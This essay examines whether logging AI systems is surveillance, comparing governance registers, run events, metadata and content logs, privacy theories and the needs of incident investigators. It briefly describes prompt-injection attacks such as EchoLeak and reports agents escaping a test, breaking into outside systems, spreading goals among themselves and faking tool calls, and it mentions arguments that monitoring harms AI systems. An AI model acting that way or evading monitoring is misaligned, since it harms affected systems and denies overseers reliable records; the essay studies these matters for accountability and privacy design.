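# Does Monitoring AI Systems Amount to Surveillance? Recording State and Recording Content

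## What AI logs contain and what counts as surveillance

An AI log is a record of what an AI system did, or of what people decided about it. Software writes most of these records automatically. Providers (the companies that develop AI systems and supply them to others) and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) keep logs to find faults, divide up costs, catch misuse, and show an auditor, a regulator or a court what happened.

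Showing others what happened has become harder with AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. An agent may search files, query a database and send an email before it reports back. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) drew on a three-day workshop with thirty experts from universities, companies and government. They point out that a supervisor may see only the agent's final output, even though the event that mattered came earlier, in a tool call or a delegated subtask. Accountability therefore depends on what they call traceability, the ability to reconstruct the circumstances in which an agent acted, including the model version, the data and the approvals. *OpenAI's Telemetry* (Asimov's Addendum, 2025) goes further and urges regulators to build on the logs that companies already keep, because these show the safeguards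 actually in place as well as those promised.

Logs of an AI system at work often also record somebody using it, which raises the question of whether keeping them is surveillance. The answer depends largely on what the logs contain.

### Five kinds of record

In an invented case, a payroll clerk at a firm of 40 people is pregnant and has complications. One Tuesday afternoon she asks the firm's AI agent what leave she can take. The agent searches the firm's leave policy, asks her permission to open her leave record, opens it and answers. Depending on how the firm has configured its software, the logs now contain some or all of the following lines, listed roughly from least to most revealing.

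| Kind of record | The line it would hold |
|---|---|
| Governance event | 14 September 2026. System: staff-assistant. Status: pilot to production. Model version: 4.1. Approver: operations manager. |
| Run event | 6 October 2026, 14:06:12. Run 7f31. Agent requested permission to use the tool "leave-records". 14:06:20: user approved. |
| Usage metadata | 6 October 2026, 14:05 to 14:17. Account: payroll clerk. Model version: 4.1. Prompts: 6. Tokens: 3,900. Tools: policy-search, leave-records. |
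| Derived signal | Run 7f31. Topic: employee health, pregnancy. Sensitivity: high. Action: none. |
| Content | Run 7f31. Prompt: "I'm 20 weeks pregnant and my doctor has told me to rest. What leave can I take, and does my manager have to know why?" Also stored: her leave record and the full answer. |

The governance event belongs in a register, which lists the AI systems an organisation runs and the decisions it makes about them. Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, proposes a standard format for such registers. Each system gets an entry with its purpose, model version and degree of human oversight, and later entries record revisions, evaluations, incidents, suspensions and retirement. Reilly explicitly excludes a log of individual requests. The entry in the register at the clerk's firm dates from three weeks before her question and was not affected by it.

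Run events record steps within a single piece of work. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes two entries for each use of a tool, one for the time spent waiting for permission and one for the execution itself. In a guide for the log-search company Elastic, Niemi writes that the exported events also show whether a user approved the tool or the software approved it automatically. Every event also carries the user's email address, according to Niemi, which complicates any neat ranking of these records. The run event in the table gives only a run number, but in a log built like Claude Code's it would identify the clerk.

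Usage metadata records an interaction's account, time, model, tools, and length in tokens (the word fragments that models process), but not its text. It soon reveals a person's habits. The writer at Asimov's Addendum exported a month of personal ChatGPT data and counted 495 messages on 29 days, with a median session length of 12 minutes. The clerk's metadata shows that she used the leave tool, but not whether she was asking for herself, since handling leave is part of her job.

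A derived signal is a label, score or summary that software produces by reading content. Many AI systems have filters that check conversations for forbidden material, and the filter's log typically records the category of violation and the action taken. The software needs the user's words to produce the signal, even if the signal contains none of them. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software, warns in its instructions for scoring the safety of Claude Code prompts that if a customer has switched off the logging of prompt text, the tool scores the word that replaces the prompt. In the clerk's case, the label "pregnancy" also reveals the fact she might most want to keep private.

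Content records hold the prompts, answers, files and tool inputs. Whether a firm has them can depend on a default setting. In Claude Code's traces, which link each prompt to the steps that follow from it, Anthropic redacts prompt text, tool inputs and tool content by default, and each has a separate setting to turn it on. An administrator can choose these settings for every user. Once tool content is on, a single value can reach 60 kilobytes, or roughly ten thousand words, before the software truncates it. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, exports events that let the organisation see user prompts and model responses. So the clerk's question could be missing from one product's log and present in full in the other's, even with the same provider and employer.

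Conversations with AI systems also tend to be franker than most workplace records. Cotton (2026), in *Why the New Surveillance Doesn’t Feel Like Surveillance at All*, cites years of research in which people disclosed more about stigmatised matters to a computer than to another person, because they felt anonymous and feared less judgement. Cotton worries that a chat with a friendly assistant does not alarm people the way a camera on a pole does, although the chat may leave a more intimate record.

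### Two definitions of surveillance

Lyon (2022), in *Surveillance*, defines the term as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" for the purpose of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. Elsewhere Lyon gives the purposes as control, influence or management. Including protection matters for AI logs. If a firm records its employees' prompts so that customer data doesn't leak, it can fairly say that it is protecting people, but under the definition with four purposes the recording can still be surveillance.

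Lyon, a sociologist, treats monitoring as closely related to surveillance. An employer can monitor its staff, but it can also monitor the workplace, for instance for health and safety. The defence of logs without content rests on a similar distinction, that the firm is checking the AI system much as it would check the fire doors. Lyon grants that people use "monitoring" and "surveillance" interchangeably in workplaces, with those who prefer "surveillance" more interested in power and resistance, and others in whether the monitoring works. But Lyon's account also weakens the defence, because data can make a person visible without any operator deliberately paying attention to them. When the US National Security Agency (NSA) maintained that its use of metadata was not surveillance, Lyon commented that metadata is very revealing.

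Another sociologist, Gary Marx, objects to definitions of surveillance that include a goal of control, and counts earlier work by Lyon among them. In *Surveillance Studies*, Marx (2015) proposes a much wider definition, in which control is only one possible aim. He defines surveillance of humans as attention to other people, or to factors the observer presumes are associated with them. Its central feature is gathering data that can be connected to individuals, either by identity or as members of a category. Marx considers surveillance neither good nor bad in itself, and judges it by the setting and by how well the watchers follow the laws and customs that apply there.

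Surveillance can therefore protect privacy. Marx gives the example of the audit trails that some databases require, which record who looked at what. An AI log may protect privacy in the same way. If the agent had opened a colleague's leave record instead of the clerk's, the log might be the only way for the colleague to find out. Marx also gives an opposite example, in which an employee at a laboratory testing for AIDS sold the positive results to a mortuary.

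Under either definition, we need to know whose details a log contains, how systematically the organisation collects them, and why. The governance event in the clerk's firm contains nothing that anyone could connect to her, so it is not surveillance of her under either definition. The usage metadata is about her, and the software records a line of it for every session. Under Lyon's definition, the purpose still matters. A firm that keeps the line only to check the provider's bill can fairly argue that it is not attending to the clerk at all, but it loses that argument once a manager uses the same line to see who has been busy. Under Marx's definition, the line is surveillance in both cases, and the remaining question is whether the firm can justify it.

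### Access, control and context

Privacy is a separate matter, since people can lose it without surveillance. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, give the example of a sheet of paper that blows out of a window and into the path of someone who innocently reads it. Philosophers disagree about what the paper's owner has lost, and this disagreement bears directly on logs that nobody reads.

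On the access account, a person loses privacy when someone accesses their information, whereas on the control account they lose it earlier, when they no longer control who can. Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, traces the public dispute over Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures to this difference. Snowden revealed that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had been collecting internet and phone data in bulk, most of which no analyst looked at. Critics called this a vast invasion of privacy, but the agencies saw no invasion if the data went unread.

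Macnish sides with the access account and uses the example of a diary. Its owner leaves it in a coffee shop, returns half an hour later and finds it with a stranger, who hands it back without having opened it. Macnish holds that the owner lost control of the diary for thirty minutes but lost no privacy. Julie Inness, the most thorough defender of the control account, had objected that the access account turns real violations into mere threats. If a peeping Tom looks through her bedroom window and she hides under the bed in time, he has seen nothing of her, but surely he has invaded her privacy. Macnish replies that he has, by looking into a private room, and that having to hide is a further wrong of a different kind. Some control theorists now agree that the diary's owner lost no privacy and have adjusted their theory to fit. They say privacy depends on whether, when information flows from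 a person, it does so by that person's own doing, and no information has flowed from a closed diary.

The access account does not excuse an organisation that hoards unread logs, however. Macnish thinks that taking control of someone's information harms their security and raises the risk that somebody will read it. This harm may be even greater than a violation of privacy. People who cannot tell whether anyone has read their information are wise to act as if someone has. A stored prompt can therefore harm the clerk before anyone reads it, if the thought that her prompts are stored stops her from asking.

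Elliott and Soifer separate two interests that are usually confused here. The first is security, the interest in not having others use information to do harm, as when a manager learns of the clerk's pregnancy and passes her over for promotion. The second, which they call privacy per se, arises because people care how others see them and choose what to reveal to whom. If the colleague who looks after the firm's software reads the log and never acts on it, the clerk's security is intact, but she has lost the chance to decide when that colleague should know about the pregnancy.

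Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, distinguish weak access, in which another party acquires the information, from strong access, in which another subject perceives or understands it. A database that stores the clerk's prompt has weak access. It is disputed whether software that reads the prompt and passes on only an alert can have strong access.

Helen Nissenbaum, who teaches information science at Cornell Tech, argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that the gathering and spreading of information should follow the norms of the setting it belongs to. A patient expects a doctor to pass symptoms to a specialist but not to an employer. The theory gives no special standing to secrecy and holds that a great deal of information ought to flow. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), Nissenbaum describes a flow by five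 parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it passes (the "transmission principle"). A change in any of them can breach the norm. A passer-by who looks at someone in public can also be seen looking. A street camera removes that reciprocity, though defenders of such cameras say that anyone can see a person in public anyway.

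Suppose the clerk would otherwise have asked the person who handles personnel matters, who would have learned of a medical condition in confidence, in order to arrange leave. If the agent's log stores the prompt, whoever administers the log also receives that information, perhaps along with an outside software company, and it is no longer shared in confidence for the sake of arranging leave. Agents make such shifts likely. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) singles out those that work across both personal and professional settings, where information that is proper in one can easily turn up in the other. As Register and colleagues explain, Nissenbaum's method also weighs how the new flow affects the purposes of the setting and wider social ends, so a log that breaches the clerk's expectations could still be acceptable if it served those ends well enough.

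Nissenbaum concedes that the theory has a weakness. Norms apply to information that means something to people, such as a diagnosis or a salary. Mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates appear to mean nothing, so no norm covers them, even though software can infer meaningful facts from them. Much usage metadata looks similar, since people have no settled expectations about who may know, for example, that a conversation ran to 3,900 tokens.

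### The dispute

Defenders of content-free logs argue that organisations can keep AI systems accountable by recording versions, permissions, approvals and incidents, and that this is not surveillance because the logs omit what people wrote. Privacy critics answer that metadata identifies people and reveals what they were doing, and that records kept for oversight end up being used for other purposes. Jenkins and colleagues call the problem a paradox because the user identifiers, interaction metadata and selected content that make an agent's errors traceable may themselves amount to surveillance. A medical agent that could make catastrophic errors has to be auditable, but its audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. Jenkins and colleagues do not expect engineering alone to resolve this, because somebody still has to judge how much loss of privacy is acceptable for the sake of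 accountability.

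## Logs that record governance events and leave out content

The strongest argument for logs without content comes from designs that leave people out of the record from the start, and Reilly's register is a detailed example. Reilly published it in August 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is one author's work in progress and expires in February 2027. No organisation has to follow it, but its rules are precise enough to show how much a firm could prove about its AI systems without storing anything its staff or customers typed.

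Reilly starts from four questions that regulators, customers, auditors and insurers now ask organisations: which AI systems do you run, what data enters them, on what authority, and who answers for the outcome? Most organisations reply with a spreadsheet or a completed questionnaire. An outsider can't tell when it was written, or whether somebody tidied it up after an accident. The register is meant to make such statements checkable. Others still have to judge whether the systems are lawful, safe or fair.

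### What goes into the register

Each system's entry has public fields and concealed ones. Anyone can read the public fields, which show the system's purpose, model version, status and human oversight, whether it processes personal data, and whether the provider or the operator may train models on what people enter. The operator conceals the rest, including the categories of data, the retention period and the role accountable for the system, until it chooses to show them to someone. Reilly's example is an assistant that sorts customer-support tickets and drafts first replies. A reader of the register can see that the assistant is in production, handles personal data and works with a human in the loop, but not which outside companies receive the data.

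One of the concealed fields lists the purposes for which the system may use each category of data. The payroll clerk's firm might declare that its staff assistant uses leave records only to arrange leave. If a manager later had the assistant rank employees by sick days, an auditor could compare that use with the firm's own signed statement. The firm has to register any change to the list before the new use begins, so amending it afterwards leaves evidence that the change came late. But the field doesn't control the running system, so somebody still has to notice the misuse.

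Reilly defines ten types of event. Seven cover the system's life cycle, from registration to decommissioning. The other three record a person's request about their data, the erasure of a field, and a periodic statement of what the register covers. An incident entry gives the kind and scale of the harm but never identifies the people affected. In Reilly's worked example, a configuration error shows the support assistant's draft replies to the wrong customer for four hours. The operator enters an incident and a suspension. Years later, an investigator could establish, without reading the replies, when the operator recorded the error, which model it had registered and what oversight it had declared.

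The dates are credible because every entry contains a hash of the entry before it. A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the input produces a different string. Altering an old entry would therefore break its link to the next one. At least once a day, the operator lodges the latest hash with an independent timestamping service, which prevents the operator from rebuilding the whole chain unnoticed. As Reilly admits, an operator can still enter false information, though it can't revise the entry later. Reilly expects the most common failure to be mistaking a verified register for a well-governed system.

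The rules on privacy are strict. No entry may contain:

- personal data in readable form;
- prompts, outputs or samples of them, even as hashes;
- anything that directly identifies a person whose data the system processes, even as a hash;
- a record of AI use by an identifiable employee.

With individual requests excluded as well, the format has no place even for the fact that the clerk asked a question.

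A register proves nothing about the systems an organisation left out, and more cryptography can't fix that. Reilly proposes a signed statement of which parts of the organisation the register covers, how the operator looked for AI systems there, and which gaps the operator knows about. Suggested methods include checking expenses, inspecting outgoing network traffic and reviewing the applications that staff sign in to. An operator can instead rely on what people declare, but Reilly advises outsiders to treat that as weak evidence of completeness. Network traffic and sign-in records partly record what employees do, so a firm may have to examine its employees' activity, at some loss of privacy, to compile a convincing register, even though the register lists only AI systems.

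### How a commitment conceals a value

The operator publishes a commitment, which conceals a field but lets the operator prove its value later. Suppose the clerk's firm doesn't want to announce that its assistant handles sensitive data such as health records, but may have to prove to an auditor that it declared this from the beginning. In simplified form, the field is called "special_categories" and its value is "yes".

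1. The firm's software generates a salt, a random string of at least 128 bits, and never uses it for another field.
2. It joins the field's name, the salt and the value, with a zero byte between them, and hashes the result: c = H(name || 0x00 || salt || 0x00 || value). Here H is the hash function, by default one called SHA-256, || means "followed by", and 0x00 is the zero byte.
3. The firm publishes c, which is the commitment, and keeps the salt and the value to itself.
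4. The software hashes the record's commitments together in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single value remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last value is its root, which the firm also publishes.

Nobody knows a practical way to work back from c to the value. The firm also can't realistically find a different salt that would make "no" produce the same c, so it can't change its answer. The calculation includes the name so that the firm can't present the "yes" from one field as the answer to another.

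When the auditor asks about sensitive data, the firm sends the field's name, its value, its salt and the few neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root. The auditor recalculates c, works up to the root, checks that it matches the one in the published record, and confirms that the record is in the register. Reilly calls this selective disclosure, because the auditor learns one field and nothing about the others. The firm signs each response and names the recipient in it, so that it can trace a leaked copy. Auditors may be tempted to ask for more than they need, since requesting another field takes almost no effort. Reilly urges recipients to ask for the minimum and suggests that operators also record the requests in the register, where others can see which recipients repeatedly ask for everything.

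To erase a field, the firm destroys the value and the salt, including any backups, and adds a log entry recording which field it erased and why. The commitment stays in the log, so the chain still verifies, but the firm can no longer show what value the commitment stood for. An auditor who received the value before the erasure still has it, and only a contract can make the auditor delete it. Reilly leaves open whether a firm that keeps the hash has met a legal duty to erase, which is a question of European data protection law.

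A yes/no field is the hardest to protect. Someone who obtains the salt can hash the name, the salt and "yes", and compare the result with the published commitment. If they match, the value is "yes"; otherwise it is "no". A stronger hash function would not prevent this. Without the salt, the same person would have to combine each guess with every possible salt, of which there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion billion attempts per second, testing "yes" alone would take about eleven trillion years.

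Reilly is not quite consistent about whether values can be guessed. In discussing erasure, Reilly warns that a value from a small range can still be guessed afterwards, but in discussing security, Reilly says that an attacker without the salt can't try every possible value. Both claims can be right only if a copy of the salt survives the erasure. This could plausibly happen if a firm deletes the values from its main database but forgets a backup of the salts. Ordinary disclosure is less of a worry, because anyone who receives a salt that way also receives the value. The protection therefore depends on how well the firm looks after its salts, which outsiders can't check.

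This also explains the ban on hashed names and prompts. A salted hash hides a name from most people, but anyone who has the salt and suspects a particular person can use the hash to confirm the suspicion.

### What an empty-looking register gives away

Even if an operator follows all of these rules, outsiders can infer from a burst of suspensions that something has gone wrong before the operator describes it, and they can estimate roughly how much AI the organisation runs from the number of entries. Reilly suggests adding entries in batches on a fixed schedule. That is hard to reconcile with another of Reilly's rules, which requires the operator to publish the register's new state immediately after entering an incident or suspension. Batching those entries would give investigators a less precise timeline to check.

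Timing can also expose a person. If the clerk asks what data the assistant holds about her and nobody else has made such a request all year, a colleague who sees the entry's date may guess that the request was hers. Reilly therefore advises operators to group these entries when there are few of them. Job titles pose a similar problem in small organisations. The register names an accountable role, not an individual, but a firm of 40 people probably has only one operations manager. Reilly conceals this field by default, which protects the manager from strangers but makes little difference with colleagues who already know who runs the system.

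Someone could also match registers from several organisations that mention the same providers, subcontractors or evaluation reports. Reilly considers this mostly a benefit, since it could show how many organisations depend on a single model. It is riskier for a small operator with an unusual set of suppliers, which may conceal its model and hosting for that reason. Most of these leaks concern the organisation, and the few that concern individuals come from rare events such as a data request. A public record of what AI an organisation runs is worth these minor leaks.

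### Logs closer to the agent's work

A register contains little information about what an agent did at a given moment. Organisations that want this information need records of individual actions, and several designs try to provide them while leaving out content or restricting access to it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most elaborate design, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, for agents that deal with other organisations. Before an agent takes an action with legal consequences, a checkpoint called a legal interlock tests the action against contract clauses written so that software can apply them. The checkpoint then allows the action, denies it, escalates it to a responsible person, or forwards it to the system with the authority to decide. The resulting record contains the agent's registered identity, the clause and its version, the verdict,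 the time, and a digest (hash) of what the agent sent or received.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with a payment from one bank to another. The checkpoint compares the client's instruction with the spending limit of the bank's agent and with the contract between the parties. If the amount is over the limit, the checkpoint has to consult a central control system before releasing the money. The record of the verdict then goes to that system, and the payment details stay with the banks. Someone who later reads the record can tell whether the agent had authority to pay, but not what the payment was for.

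The parties can also choose to keep an encrypted recording of the content, which they may open only on agreed terms. They can then use the digest to prove that a recording produced in a dispute is the original. Blycha and colleagues compare this to aircraft, where one recorder stores operating data and another stores the sounds of the flight deck. International aviation rules reserve the voice recordings for accident and incident investigations, unless a court or similar authority decides that disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the AI version, the terms for opening the recording come from a contract. This leaves a gap, because the clerk's employer would sign the contract that governs its agent, but the clerk, whose words the recording would contain, would not.

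If the digest is a plain hash without a salt, anyone who can guess a short, predictable message can confirm the guess, which Reilly's ban prevents. In *Traccia*, Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026) rely much more heavily on hashing. They describe a commercial platform that turns prompts, token counts and tool calls into hashed evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act, and they maintain that it does so without invading privacy. A hash keeps the text from a casual reader, but software must process the text to make the hash, and a log with a hash for every prompt still records that somebody sent each one.

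PegasusAI Studio, a web platform on which scientists use AI agents to run computations on shared machines, lets users decide whether to have content recorded. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pegasus AI Studio* that the platform always records each user's tokens, sessions, messages, models and the duration of tool calls. It keeps the text of prompts and answers, and the commands passed to tools, only if the user agrees. An introductory tour asks for consent with no answer selected in advance, and keeps asking until the user chooses. If the software can't read the setting, it treats the user as having refused. Each trace also carries a consent marker, and the collecting software strips the content from any trace that lacks one, so an outdated setting elsewhere in the system doesn't let text through.

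The platform is careful with content but much less careful with information about its users. Its dashboard shows administrators each user's usage and cost. When a computation fails, the platform also records whether the user asked the assistant for help and whether a second attempt succeeded, which Thareja and colleagues call a failure episode. These records contain none of the user's text, but the recording is always on and administrators can read the results. The stated purpose is to learn which kinds of agent action succeed without human correction, though Thareja and colleagues had not yet collected any user feedback for that evaluation. A supervisor could also use the records to see which researchers were struggling.

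The default settings of common software probably affect more people than either of these designs. Many AI tools follow the format of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data programs emit about their own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises that software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large, but that developers should let users opt in. The same applies to the arguments and results of tool calls. By default, the software should still record the model's name, token counts, the name of any tool it uses and, if available, a conversation identifier.

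These conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, according to a notice in its *Generative AI semantic conventions*. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reviewed them in August 2026, after the move, and found that capturing content was still opt-in. Content is therefore off by default, but this is only a recommendation, and a single setting can reverse it. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a tutorial from May 2026, readers turn on full content capture for the coding assistant Copilot so they can view its conversations as a chat. Products can also handle content differently. Grafana's tool for observing agents stores the system prompts, input messages and output messages that the customer's software sends to it, according to the company's *Data handling and privacy*.

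For production use with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends a third arrangement, in which the developer stores the content elsewhere and puts only a reference to it in the log. The firm can then give its engineers access to the log and restrict the conversations to a smaller group. But the upload function is meant to work independently of the log's opt-in settings, so a firm could truthfully tell an employee that the log contains no prompts while another database holds all of them. Anyone who relies on the absence of content has to ask about all of the firm's storage, not just the log.

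### Whether the machine is the one being watched

Reilly's privacy argument is that the register is about systems, not people. The clerk's question about leave tests how far that argument extends. If her firm used each of these designs with content recording switched off, and its contract clauses covered opening a leave record, her request would leave the following traces.

| Design | Trace of the clerk's request |
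|---|---|
| Reilly | None |
| Blycha and colleagues | Staff-assistant; clause and version; verdict: allow; 6 October 2026, 14:06; digest |
| Thareja and colleagues | Her account; 1 session; 6 messages; tokens by type; duration of tool calls; model and provider |
| OpenTelemetry | Conversation identifier; model; token counts; tool: leave-records |

The argument holds for Reilly's register. Its entries describe the assistant that all 40 employees use, and they change when the firm changes the assistant. In the other designs, a line exists because she asked something. The line in the second row names only the machine, but its time matches her afternoon's work, and the firm's sign-in records might be enough to link it to her. The discussion of metadata covers what else such traces reveal.

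Logs often link an agent's actions to its user deliberately. In Claude Code, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), events that occur while the agent handles a prompt carry that prompt's identifier, so an investigator can reconstruct everything the agent did in response to one instruction. This is useful when an agent deletes the wrong file, but it also means that a complete history of the agent's actions is a history of what one person asked for. PegasusAI Studio goes further, since its agents run under the user's own account. Thareja and colleagues explain that the scheduler and the audit trail treat a job submitted by an agent as one submitted by the user. There are good reasons for this, since a shared facility must stop an agent from exceeding its user's privileges and has to know whose allocation it is using. But the resulting record is about the user as well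 as the machine.

A register of systems can also reveal information about individuals. Reilly counts two deployments of the same model for different purposes as two systems. If only one clerk used a payroll assistant, an entry about its suspension would also be an entry about her work. Blycha and colleagues want every agent to be registered separately, including the copies and helpers that agents create for themselves. They also want a full legal record to be kept after an agent is gone, even if it existed for only thirty seconds. If an agent is created to serve one request and then disappears, a list of agents is nearly a list of requests. The distinction between recording systems and recording their use works best for systems that last a long time and serve many people.

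Logs of AI agents can also record the people who supervise them. Blycha and colleagues would log each approval under a named person, so that an organisation can tell who has been approving things without reviewing them. They also expect to train software on those decisions to predict when the supervisor would have refused. Holding supervisors to account is reasonable, because an approval given without review protects nobody. But such a log still systematically tracks how a particular employee works, even if it contains no content and is officially about an AI agent.

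Reilly writes that a governance inventory sits "one small step away from a surveillance instrument". An organisation that records which systems it runs could start recording which employees used them and when, without changing the format or making an obvious decision to do so. Reilly therefore forbids any field that records individual use, and requires organisations that need to monitor individuals to do it elsewhere, with notice and a proper justification. This rule keeps data on individuals out of the register, but it can't stop a firm from maintaining a second log. The clerk's employer could publish an exemplary register and store every prompt in another database, and she would have no more privacy than before.

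The argument also assumes that monitoring a machine does not wrong it, which may be false if AI systems can have interests. Whether they can is unresolved. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that counts surveillance, confinement, modification and shutdown among the prima facie harms to an AI system's welfare, meaning harms that other considerations could outweigh. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes a related argument by Long, Sebo and Sims that safety practices could be ethically fraught if models turned out to have interests. Leaving out content wouldn't help the machine, because recording its verdicts, tools and errors still monitors it just as closely. An agent that regarded monitoring as harmful might also try to shield other agents from it, but *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* reports no established link between such concern and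 collusion in current models.

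## What an investigation cannot learn without content

Many people who study AI incidents want more than a record of the system's state, because the cause often lies in what somebody told the system. Suppose the agent, after answering the clerk, had emailed her leave record to all 40 employees. The register would show which model was in service and who approved it. The run log would show that the agent used the email tool at 14:11 and that the software approved this automatically.

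An investigator could still explain the email in at least four ways. The clerk may have asked the agent to tell "everyone who needs to know", and the agent took that too broadly. Somebody may have hidden an instruction (a prompt injection) in the leave policy, which the agent read before answering. The model may have misread a clear request. Or the email tool may have turned her manager's address into the staff mailing list. The run log would look the same in all four cases, but the firm would have to fix something different in each.

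The table shows how far each kind of record would help with the questions an investigator is likely to ask.

| Question | Governance event | Run event | Usage metadata | Derived signal | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system acted? | Version in service that day | Run number | Model version | No | Rarely |
| Under whose authority? | Who approved the system | Who or what approved the step | Whose account | No | What the user asked for |
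| What was it told? | No | No | No | Topic at most | Yes |
| What did it do? | No | Tool and time | Tools | Type of problem, if the software noticed one | The email, its recipients and the attachment |
| Who was harmed? | Kind and scale of harm, after a report | No | No | No | People it names |

State records are the better source for the first question, since an investigator with only the prompts might not know which model version to test. The investigator cannot answer the third question without content. Logs of either kind are not enough to fully answer the last question, because the harm happens when colleagues read the email, so somebody has to ask them.

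### Finding the cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, which it sorts into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. Contextual factors include ambiguous requests and malicious web pages. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking a warning. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

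They then match each kind of record to the causes it can reveal. System documents and change logs, some of which a register could hold, help identify only system factors. User prompts and outside material help identify contextual factors. Three kinds of activity log help identify causes in all the groups: the model's written reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. The usefulness of metadata gives some support to the case for content-free logs, but its main use is to put the other records in context.

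Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw that security researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices describe what happened. But Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the notices whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, and to judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning. Even that reasoning could mislead, since it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer.

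Content matters even more when agents work together. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that some agents had adopted goals from one another. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) summarises an independent review that found about 1,200 agents exchanging messages they were not supposed to share, and faked tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Investigators could have counted the messages from a log of run events, but they had to read them to see a goal spread. The transcripts came from a test, so keeping them probably didn't compromise any customer's privacy.

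Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, want similar records for agents that write code. The usual history of a program shows what changed, but not which instructions or tools led an agent to change it. They would log each session's prompts, reasoning and tool calls, and use a signed digest to tie that log to the finished code. As they acknowledge, a valid signature doesn't prove the log is complete or true. They describe a design and report no results from using it.

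The longest list of requirements comes from *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry. The paper focuses on attacks against agents and calls for records of every message between agent and user, all the agent's reasoning, everything it reads from or writes to its memory, and the full text available to the model at each point. A malicious instruction may exist only while the agent is running, so nobody can recover it later unless it was recorded. Attackers can also plant false material in an agent's memory little by little, and logs kept for six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, may be deleted before anyone notices.

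Some state records are also too crude to interpret. A log may show where on a web page a user clicked, when the investigator needs to know whether the user clicked "approve".

Pustozerova and colleagues would keep some of this evidence out of incident reports, because an attacker could target a company to force it to publish a report containing its secrets. They suggest that standard reports avoid narrative and use broad categories, each covering enough incidents that no single one stands out. They consider the choice of what to log and what to disclose an open problem.

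The evidence for all this is expert judgement and a few cases. Neither Ezell and colleagues nor Pustozerova and colleagues measured how many incidents investigators could explain with and without content, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But when the cause is a piece of text, as in EchoLeak, it is hard to see how a record without text could reveal it.

### How much to collect

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked how much information overseers should gather. They define "visibility" as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and they consider three measures.

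The first is an identifier, which shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent. At minimum, it is a line attached to a request indicating that some AI agent sent it. A fuller version identifies a particular agent and comes with an "agent card", which may list the developer, the user and even the goals the user has set.

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's activity as it happens and may block it, without needing a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare a filter that deletes harmful text messages with a saved history of the chat. The software has to recognise a problem immediately, so it can catch an agent that exceeds its permissions but may miss harm that builds up over months.

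Activity logs provide the missing content by keeping an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. They range from brief summaries to detailed records of everything the agent does.

Chan and colleagues do not rank the three measures by intrusiveness, because each has mild and severe versions. A full agent card could expose the clerk more than a sparse log would. They propose that the amount of information should rise with the risk, so an agent trading on financial markets might face monitoring at least as strict as a human trader does. They would also limit access by detail, from statistics through records without names to records that identify people. They would limit it by quantity too, from the whole archive down to specified records that an investigator must give a compelling reason to see.

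Chan and colleagues warned that if agents take over much of what people do, information about agents may amount to information about their users. It may also be easier to collect, because so much activity passes through a few companies. They therefore called for more research and did not advocate adopting the measures immediately.

In later work, Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in incident reports and having companies store the complete logs for a limited period. Companies would keep them longer if an investigation required it or if the agent did risky work such as making purchases. Storing complete logs conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement under which a provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. A full investigation may be impossible under such an arrangement, so they suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for it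 could at least reduce misuse.

Technology is no longer the main obstacle. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a highly capable state that deployed a model itself. Ansari also points out that monitoring each query affects users' privacy directly, unlike monitoring a model's training. Access for outsiders is still unsettled, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists access to user logs as an open problem.

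### What governments could ask for

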